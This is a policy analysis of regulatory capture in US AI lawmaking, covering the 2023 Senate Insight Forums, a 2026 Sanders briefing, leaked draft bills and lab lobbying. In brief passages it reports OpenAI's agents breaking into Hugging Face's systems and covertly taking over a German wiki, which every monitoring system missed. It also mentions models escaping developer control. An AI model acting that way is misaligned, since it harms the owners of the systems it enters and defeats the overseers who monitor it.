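| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 25% |
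| 7 | 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risk | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | 11 | 52% |
| All | | | 165 | about 72 | 44% |

Some guests are hard to classify. At the fourth forum, for instance, Miller counts seven people from industry and two consultants. But the totals for the first six forums agree, at 44 business guests out of 108. A few people came twice, so fewer than 165 people filled the 165 seats.

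Business representatives held 59 of the 143 seats at the eight later forums, or 41 per cent. Universities had 19 and labour unions 13. The other 52 went mostly to think tanks, civil-rights groups and other non-profit organisations, and a few went to current and former officials. Unions were best represented at the workforce forum, where they had five of the 15 seats.

The mix of businesses also changed as the series went on. The later guests came from Mastercard, Sony Music, Spotify and the dating company Match Group, among others, and many of these firms buy AI or worry about it copying their work. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together sent only eight of the 143 later guests. The later guest lists give much less support than the first to the concern that frontier developers in particular captured the series.

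But most senators came only to the first forum. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists 11 senators who attended part of the two forums on 8 November, five on 29 November, five at the national security forum and two at the eighth forum, on long-term risk. The first forum had 22 guests and at least 65 senators, while the eighth had 17 guests and, by Miller's list, at most six senators. A fair balance over all nine forums therefore couldn't make up for the imbalance at the first, which most senators attended. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth forum, was glad that the later ones were more diverse but unhappy that the first, and probably the most visible, was not.

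Mike Capps, the head of an AI company and a guest at the seventh forum, told Fortune (2023) that he saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes and senators dropping in to listen. Staff write most of the text of a bill, so their presence may have mattered more than a senator's, though nobody has published their notes.

### What the guests argued about

The later forums worked best when people with opposite interests discussed a specific proposal. At the seventh, senators could see exactly where two groups with money at stake disagreed about the draft NO FAKES Act, which would stop people from making digital copies of a performer's voice or likeness without consent. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, but the Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, was not ready to support it. The association wanted better protection for free speech, and it objected that a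 duty to label film scenes as made with AI could amount to compelled speech.

An outside expert could also challenge a technical claim that suited the companies. AI developers often argued that they needed huge amounts of copyrighted material to train their models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told the seventh forum that this wasn't necessarily true and that the companies might not know how to train models with less. Senators couldn't have settled the point on the spot, but they now knew it was disputed.

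The fourth forum gave its 16 guests only two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Several attendees told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of that time. He said Ukraine had used his product to identify Russian soldiers and others had used it to find people who abuse children. A labour leader answered that facial recognition had also helped to watch workers and unmask protesters. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, wanted to say more about banks whose algorithms treat some communities unfairly, but there wasn't time to raise a hand again.

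The national security forum had the weakest opposition, with only two civil-society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union facing a group drawn mainly from technology and defence. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. He then put the first few questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had also attended the first forum. Schmidt and most of the technology guests asked for more government money to speed up AI development, and according to Miller there was little discussion of the risks of spending it. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, objected that spending billions of taxpayers' dollars required strict oversight.

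Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed a few weeks later said companies can use talk of a race with China to set the agenda. At this forum, though, Schumer raised the theme before any company had spoken. The guest list and the opening speech don't show whether he had picked it up from industry earlier or believed it for independent reasons.

### The forum on long-term risk

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios", the term used in its title. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also attended. OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, and Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan. Other participants included Janet Haven of the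 research group Data & Society and Amanda Ballantyne of the union federation AFL-CIO.

Schumer began by asking each of the 17 guests for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" in 30 seconds or less. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Here the catastrophe would come from artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Bourgon gave a figure in double digits but doubted that an exact number was useful. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation compared the risk to other hypothetical risks, such as physicists accidentally creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do.

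Russell told Miller afterwards that several people had put the probability at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He was surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it. If Russell's account is right, it shows how closely people's advice can match their interests, but not which came first. Someone who thinks AI is safe is more likely to invest in it or take a job building it, and someone who thinks it could kill everyone may go to work for a group that campaigns against it. Russell was also describing his opponents in a continuing argument, as he had signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

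The guests discussed regulatory capture directly. Omaar recalled a conversation about whether alarm over AI came from real fear or from other motives, such as companies like OpenAI wanting to keep out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea. Their dismissal is poor evidence against it, since people from OpenAI and Anthropic were present and the safety advocates had their own reasons to reject a theory that discredited their warnings. Casado and Andrew Ng, an AI investor, also attended, but no public account records how each guest responded.

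The second hour was for solutions, and Russell thought the group needed more time on them. Okezue Bell, president of the youth group Fidutam, said participants also disagreed about whether general intelligence should be the main worry. Several speakers argued that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would also reduce long-term danger. A senator who attended would have heard at least three positions: that the extreme risk was serious, that it was close to zero, and that nearer harms deserved attention first. Besides the hosts, Miller's list of senators who attended includes only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla.

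### Objections, and the case for closed doors

Senators from both parties objected to the first forum, for different reasons. Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He asked why Congress would invite the biggest monopolists to give tips on how to make more money, and then shut the public out (Fortune, 2023). Another Fortune (2023) report includes the complaint that the forum was the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of the railroad and oil barons. Hawley supported regulation. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted companies to need licences for high-risk AI systems, and the day before the forum they had led a public hearing on AI, which has a full transcript.

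Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attended but called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws and asked why even reporters had to stay outside. Other critics complained that the rules muzzled senators. Civil-society groups worried about corporate influence. Justine Bateman, a film director and member of three Hollywood unions and guilds, pointed out that only one of the first 43 guests was an artist.

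Hawley objected mostly to who was invited, and the later guest lists partly addressed his complaint. Warren objected to the secrecy, but all nine forums stayed closed.

The main defence of the closed format was that people speak more openly in private, where senators can admit they don't understand something and executives can answer without worrying about news coverage. Capps, who defended the closed format, was surprised by how well-informed the senators' questions were. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, said she had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" but learned a lot. Young expected guests to disagree more about the role of government than they did, and told an interviewer in late November that he was encouraged by the series.

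These comments suggest that people found the meetings useful, but that alone does not justify secrecy. Privacy helps senators most if it leads companies to say things that hurt their own interests. The accounts Miller collected contain no clear example of this, though such admissions could have been made and kept secret. Company guests asked for research money and for the Pentagon to become a better customer, and they described the benefits of their products, as they might have done in a public hearing. The format also let confident speakers talk for longer, as some felt Ton-That did, and left the public unable to correct any mistakes the speakers made.

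### What reached the roadmap

The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap for the Senate's committees that had no legal force and included no draft bill.

Its most concrete request was for Congress to raise spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The hosts took the figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created and Eric Schmidt had chaired. Research funding had also been the main concern of the industry guests at the second forum. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller then that the subject seemed to resonate with Schumer.

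The roadmap was less definite about rules. On long-term risk, it recommended that committees work out when developers should have to test a model before release, but it did not propose a requirement. It supported a comprehensive federal privacy law, which most guests at the sixth forum had wanted in some form. It also recommended that committees consider protecting people from unauthorised copies of their voice and likeness, as the actors' union had urged, and that they encourage labels on AI-generated election material.

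So the roadmap was firmest on spending and on subjects where the guests broadly agreed, and vaguest where company representatives and safety advocates had clashed. Critics took this as proof that industry had got its way. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and other civil-society groups responded with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that the hosts had favoured public investment in the industry over binding rules, even though independent experts had spent months explaining the harms AI was already causing.

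A simpler explanation for the vagueness is that two Democrats and two Republicans had to sign the same document, and a text that needs agreement from both parties tends to be vague where they differ. Spending on research appeals to both, particularly when it is justified by competition with China.

### Does the 2023 series pass the test for capture?

The roadmap changed no law, so it only weakly fits the first part of the test, a policy against the public interest. A critic could point instead to the lack of legislation. Schumer said in late November 2023 that legislation was months away, but three years later Congress still had no comprehensive law on frontier AI. Corrosive capture (influence that keeps rules weak) would produce that result, but anyone who thinks early rules would have slowed useful technology for little gain would consider it a success.

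The second part is industry influence, and the companies clearly had access. Their chief executives spoke to two-thirds of the Senate without taking a question, and the hosts later asked for the kind of spending that industry guests had requested. But Carpenter and Moss ask whether policy shifted toward the industry, and the hosts' views look much the same before and after the forums. Schumer had already put innovation in the name of his plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, when he announced the series as part of it in June 2023. The $32 billion figure comes from the commission's 2021 report. On the day of the second forum, before most of the guests had spoken, the four hosts introduced a bill that would set up a programme to pay people for finding flaws in AI systems and require several studies.

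If companies did shape the hosts' outlook, they may have done so before the forums began, possibly through Schmidt's commission. But Congress chose to create that commission, and its figure for research spending may have been sensible. The failure to pass a law also has other possible causes. Any bill has to get through committees and both chambers, and within a year or so of the last forum there was party disagreement, a presidential election and a change in control of the Senate.

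Researchers could learn more by comparing the guests' written statements with the roadmap and looking for requests or wording in it that appear only in companies' statements. They could also check whether requests from unions and civil-rights groups were as likely to be included as those from technology firms. Even a clear difference would not show what the senators heard elsewhere, because company lobbyists could visit their offices at other times. There is good evidence that access was unequal at the start and that the agenda suited the industry, but nobody has shown that the forums changed policy.

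### Sanders's briefing in 2026

Sanders chose a very different panel. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported a week ahead that he had invited senators of both parties to a private briefing from 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 September 2026. In his letter to them, Sanders cited Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor his former employer, OpenAI, took the dangers of AI seriously. Sanders wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" of the issue.

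The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Hinton did some of the foundational research behind modern AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its risks. Tegmark is a professor at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The briefing lasted an hour, so each speaker could have about 20 minutes, compared with seven minutes at the forum on long-term risk.

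Stan described the three as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules, and noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. But Tegmark has a different kind of stake, because his organisation wants particular laws. He had helped to write the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and was one of 21 guests at that year's forum on innovation. The briefings differed from the 2023 forums in the choice of speakers. Those forums also had no cameras, although Stan suggested that privacy would remove the pressure to perform for cameras that had shaped the earlier sessions.

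There seems to be no public count of the senators who attended, and the speakers' remarks afterwards were mostly about their own message. Hinton said as he left that perhaps one year remained to set limits, according to *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026), a report for HuffPost's Greek edition. Tegmark told a Fox reporter that concern about AI was finally getting through to Washington and called for an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) described the briefing as bipartisan. These accounts don't show what senators asked or whether anyone changed their mind.

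The obvious criticism of the panel is that it included no dissenters. Sanders had hosted a similar event on Capitol Hill that spring, with Tegmark and three other computer scientists from America and China. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, all four agreed that the gravest warnings were not overstated, including Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Many AI researchers think such estimates are far too high, but a senator who knew the subject only from these two events would not have heard why. In theory, an official learns more from advisers who lean in opposite directions.

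Cotra's evidence depended less on the speaker's general outlook because the investigation concerned a particular incident, and senators could ask what the agents had done and how anyone found out. Stan reports that in a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for two months, and that two outside researchers discovered this by searching the internet after every monitoring system had missed it. Companies have little reason to volunteer that kind of information. But OpenAI's staff would have known things about the agents' training that no outsider did, and they were not at the briefing to correct mistakes.

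Sanders could also argue that the companies had plenty of other chances to be heard. That same month, OpenAI was publicly urging Congress to pass safety rules and AI laboratories were commenting on a draft Senate bill. Hearing both sides in one room is still more useful than hearing them separately over a month, because speakers can answer each other in front of the senators.

The three experts did not persuade Sanders to write a law. By 4 September, 12 days before the briefing, he and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (PBS News, 2026) reported that they formally unveiled it on 23 September, with a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI. That later date, taken alone,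 could wrongly suggest that the briefing produced the bill. Sanders had already settled on a policy when he picked experts likely to support the concern behind it.

That is a common use of expert advice, and it makes capture harder to diagnose. Here the politician controlled which experts the other senators heard, whereas in the usual account of capture, experts influence politicians. The briefing could still have influenced those senators. The ban had not become law by early December 2026, so there was no adopted policy to judge under the first part of the test.

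### The draft that insiders saw first

Access to a bill's text may matter more than a briefing. In early September 2026, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on an AI safety bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that frontier developers and public advocacy groups were already sending Senate staff comments on the unreleased draft. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Gold's sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

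Circulating a draft in private lets developers warn that a definition covers the wrong models, and lets advocates point out loopholes, before senators have committed themselves in public. It also gives those who see the text a head start, because a small company or civil-rights group without a copy can't object to a clause until its rivals have had weeks to suggest changes. Gold reports that advocacy groups were among those commenting, which makes this draft less one-sided than one that only companies had seen. But Gold doesn't name the groups or the developers, so outsiders couldn't tell who was missing.

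OpenAI wanted Congress to move fast. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, wrote that week that lawmakers should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection" and that the company intended to use the open "policy window". Gold and Wu reported on 14 September that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were more sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Two of the leading developers therefore disagreed about the negotiations, which matters for any charge of capture by "the AI companies".

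Company leaders also had private meetings with individual senators, such as the one planned for late July between Altman, Huang and Mark Warner. In late September, several of them met President Trump at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) presented this as a sign of how little part Congress was playing. One-to-one meetings leave outsiders even less to examine than the Insight Forums did, since the forums had published guest lists, written statements and many witnesses with different interests who could talk to a reporter afterwards.

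Despite all this access, the bill had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the text and any committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the election.

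Tougher proposals followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

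If the Klobuchar and Cruz bill returns, its successive drafts and the comments staff received would be a better test of company influence than anything from the 2023 forums. But the senators would have to publish them, or someone would have to leak them.

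## Do leading AI companies seek safety rules in order to keep rivals out?

On 16 October 2026, while the Klobuchar and Cruz draft was still private, Politico published a leaked federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been passing to congressional offices. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, complained that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley. AI safety advocates complained that it was too weak to stop a dangerous model. Both accused Anthropic of writing rules to suit itself, but they had different benefits in mind. Sacks made the older accusation, which treats safety rules as a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that falls harder on new competitors than on established firms.

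### How a safety rule could shut out a newcomer

Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and AI safety rules could help leading companies do this in several ways. The simplest is by imposing a cost that doesn't depend on a firm's size. Suppose every developer has to write a safety plan, pay outside auditors and keep a compliance team, and that this costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a firm that brings in $500 million, but 20 per cent for one that brings in $10 million, which may be more than the smaller firm could ever make in profit.

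A large firm could gain from such a rule even though it also has to pay. If a new rival would take $300 million a year of the firm's profit, and the rule makes the rival's entry one percentage point less likely, the firm's expected gain is $3 million for a cost of $2 million. This would be true even if the rule did nothing for safety.

Licences protect incumbents more strongly, because officials can refuse them to a newcomer no matter how much it is willing to pay. Some rules would also be impossible for open-weight developers to follow. Once the public has downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor users or switch the model off, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. A law that required both would therefore remove the closed developers' cheapest competition. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage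 over open-source developers. The memo gave one engineer's opinion, not the company's strategy, but people inside the leading firms had evidently noticed the threat.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson argues in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that a large company can easily afford the fixed cost of audits, while liability for harm grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. He thinks an approval process based on model size would hurt Meta most, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

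### From licences to pacing

Critics' first well-known example of a leading AI company seeking rules that could keep rivals out was Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also said new rules should not slow down smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale. The established companies at the hearing disagreed about the agency, which Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, opposed.

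That October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Ng invests in AI and later attended the Senate's forum on long-term risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. Hassabis rejected the accusation.

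Altman's proposal is some of the best evidence for the charge, since a licence is the kind of regulation that most resembles the old airline board. But he had dropped the idea by May 2025, when he told Senator Ted Cruz that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous". By then DeepSeek and other competitors had come much closer to OpenAI, so a company that wanted licences to hold off rivals had more reason to want them than in 2023. Perhaps Altman had changed his mind about the risks or the politics. He may also have proposed licensing because it sounded responsible and Congress was unlikely to act on it.

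Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that it had backed a California law with an exemption for smaller companies. A Lawfare analysis of Amodei's writing also found repeated appeals to spare young companies that are not working at the frontier. Anthropic does earn money from start-ups that build products on its models, but it could still prefer that fewer of them train models of their own.

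Amodei asked for much more in 2026. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) picked out his call for the government to be able to stop dangerous models. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

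1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

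Erickson quotes Sacks as replying that the companies should stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law in order to "form a cartel". If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, Sacks added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He was willing for them to slow down as long as they asked for nothing in return, and he preferred product liability to an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that someone had orchestrated Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

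Some supporters of strict regulation were just as suspicious of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should police itself, even if Amodei was sincere. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

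Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase his critics can use against him. A company that slows down alone loses customers to companies that don't, but it would keep its market position if its competitors slowed down too. That is a good reason to coordinate if the danger is real, but it also makes the plan look like a cartel.

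Pacing would protect the leading companies only if it also applied to the companies behind them. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had to stop advancing for four months, an open-weight developer four months behind would catch up. Limits on every company that approached the frontier would instead keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei's outline allows either version, so who gained would depend on how the rules defined a covered company.

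### When rivals agree to slow down

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say the companies made most of their agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed its proposals.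 They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

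To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that four executives who praised the same plan on the same day had actually agreed to carry it out. Altman may have made that a little easier by writing that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. There seems to be no public ruling yet.

Even a verdict would not settle whether the companies sought regulation to exclude rivals. In 1961, after truckers sued railroads over a joint publicity campaign for laws against trucking, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors from lobbying together, even when they mean to hurt a rival. The AI plaintiffs avoid the issue by saying they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. To win, they must prove a private agreement to compete less, and the companies could defeat that claim even if they wanted a law that kept newcomers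 out. The suit could matter more for the documents it produces, because if it proceeds, the judge can order the companies to hand over internal messages about why they wanted to slow down.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics do not need to show that the warnings are insincere, though they often assume they do. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere advocates can help people who profit from the same rule. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did better business when the legal shops had to close. The two groups never had to meet, because politicians could vote for the law on moral grounds and the Baptists then made sure that officials enforced it.

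The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in a June 2023 essay. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open source.

In a 2014 book, Yandle and a co-author describe four forms such an alliance can take. A business may borrow moral language when no moral movement exists, businesses and campaigners may want the same law without working together, businesses may fund the campaigners, or politicians may assemble the alliance themselves. AI safety had a committed movement before the leading companies had much to sell, so the companies cannot simply have invented the cause. Sacks and Erickson point to financial ties between Anthropic's investors and safety groups, which would make this an alliance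 of the third kind.

Yandle's account helps explain why a law passes, but it can't be used to judge whether the law is good. Two environmental measures with similar alliances behind them turned out very differently. In 1977 Congress in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep their customers. Electricity users ended up paying for equipment that some power stations hardly needed. About a decade later DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported an international agreement to phase them out. DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the agreement still did an enormous amount of good.

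Yandle thought these alliances tend to produce worse laws than the public could otherwise have had. A special tax on Sunday alcohol sales might have cut drinking as much as a ban did, without enriching bootleggers. But nobody has tested the theory systematically, and in any given case a critic still has to describe the better law. If outside tests would catch a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they would do so whether or not Anthropic profited from the requirement. Anthropic's profit is a reason to check who pays for the tests and whether a cheaper rule would work as well.

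### Whom the thresholds spare

The worked example above assumed that every developer pays the $2 million, but neither California's law nor New York's works that way. Legislators have mostly used two filters, one for the computing power used to train a model and one for money.

| Bill | Operations used in training | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
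| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ | Main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $100 million spent on training compute |
| RAISE Act, as later amended (in force from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | Above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Anthropic's federal draft, September 2026 | More than 10²⁵ | $500 million in revenue |

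Under SB 53 the firm with $10 million in revenue pays nothing unless it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million. A firm that trained such a model would still be exempt from the main duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework, until its revenue passed $500 million. It would only have to publish a short report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and meet a few smaller obligations.

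The revenue test also exempts the newcomers that OpenAI or Anthropic should fear most. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. New York's original test would have covered such a company once it had spent $100 million on training compute. The amended test exempts it until it has customers. This is an odd gap in a safety law, since a model is no less dangerous when its developer has no revenue. But an incumbent trying to block its strongest challengers is unlikely to have designed the law this way.

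The exemption does much less to protect middle-sized and open-weight developers. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of it on the $2 million rule, while a company just over the $500 million line would spend 0.4 per cent. Meta's revenue is far above the line, so the exemption would not protect it from a rule that makes it hard to release open models.

Thresholds can also change. California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend updates, although only the legislature can adopt them. Anthropic's own draft set the computing line ten times lower than California's (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks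 Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks asking whether that is still the frontier. He has a point about the computing line. He also allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. His warning that the bill would damage start-ups is harder to accept, because the draft also has the $500 million revenue test and Rijo describes its main duties as applying to the biggest laboratories.

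### What the companies did with real bills

Leading AI developers have had several chances to support safety laws that might keep rivals out, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed one such bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove a planned state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

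OpenAI's and Google's opposition to SB 1047 does not show that they would oppose a law that kept rivals out, though people often cite it as proof that they don't want barriers to entry. The bill spared nearly every start-up, so it would have imposed new duties on the two companies and exposed them to lawsuits while giving them almost no protection from newcomers. A company that cared only about profit would also have opposed it.

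Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European commitments. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that large fines for technical breaches of New York's RAISE Act could threaten smaller companies, even though the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Both companies welcomed the law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with changes that brought it closer to California's.

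Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the capture theory better than OpenAI's record does. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic had published one since 2023. A rule burdens a company least when it requires what the company already does. Amodei's first pacing step follows the same order, since Anthropic would let evaluators in and then ask governments to make its competitors do the same. But OpenAI and Google also had safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, so Anthropic gained little over its closest rivals. A company that believed in a practice would also adopt it first and then campaign for it, which is how Amodei describes his "race to the top" strategy.

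The accusers have money at stake too. Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for a company that gave away open models while its competitors sold access to closed ones. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers trained models more slowly. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Huang also gave closed-door briefings to two House committees in the first week of December. These interests don't make the accusers wrong, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't make Amodei wrong about the risks.

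### The bill Anthropic circulated

The leaked draft is unusually useful because outsiders rarely see what a developer asks for in private. It is 37 pages long and doesn't name Anthropic, but the company acknowledged it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language. He said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see what a bill might look like.

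The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator of the most powerful models, and outside evaluators would assess them every 180 days. If a model threatened a catastrophe, the department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend it, initially for 45 days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, and states could no longer make their own rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

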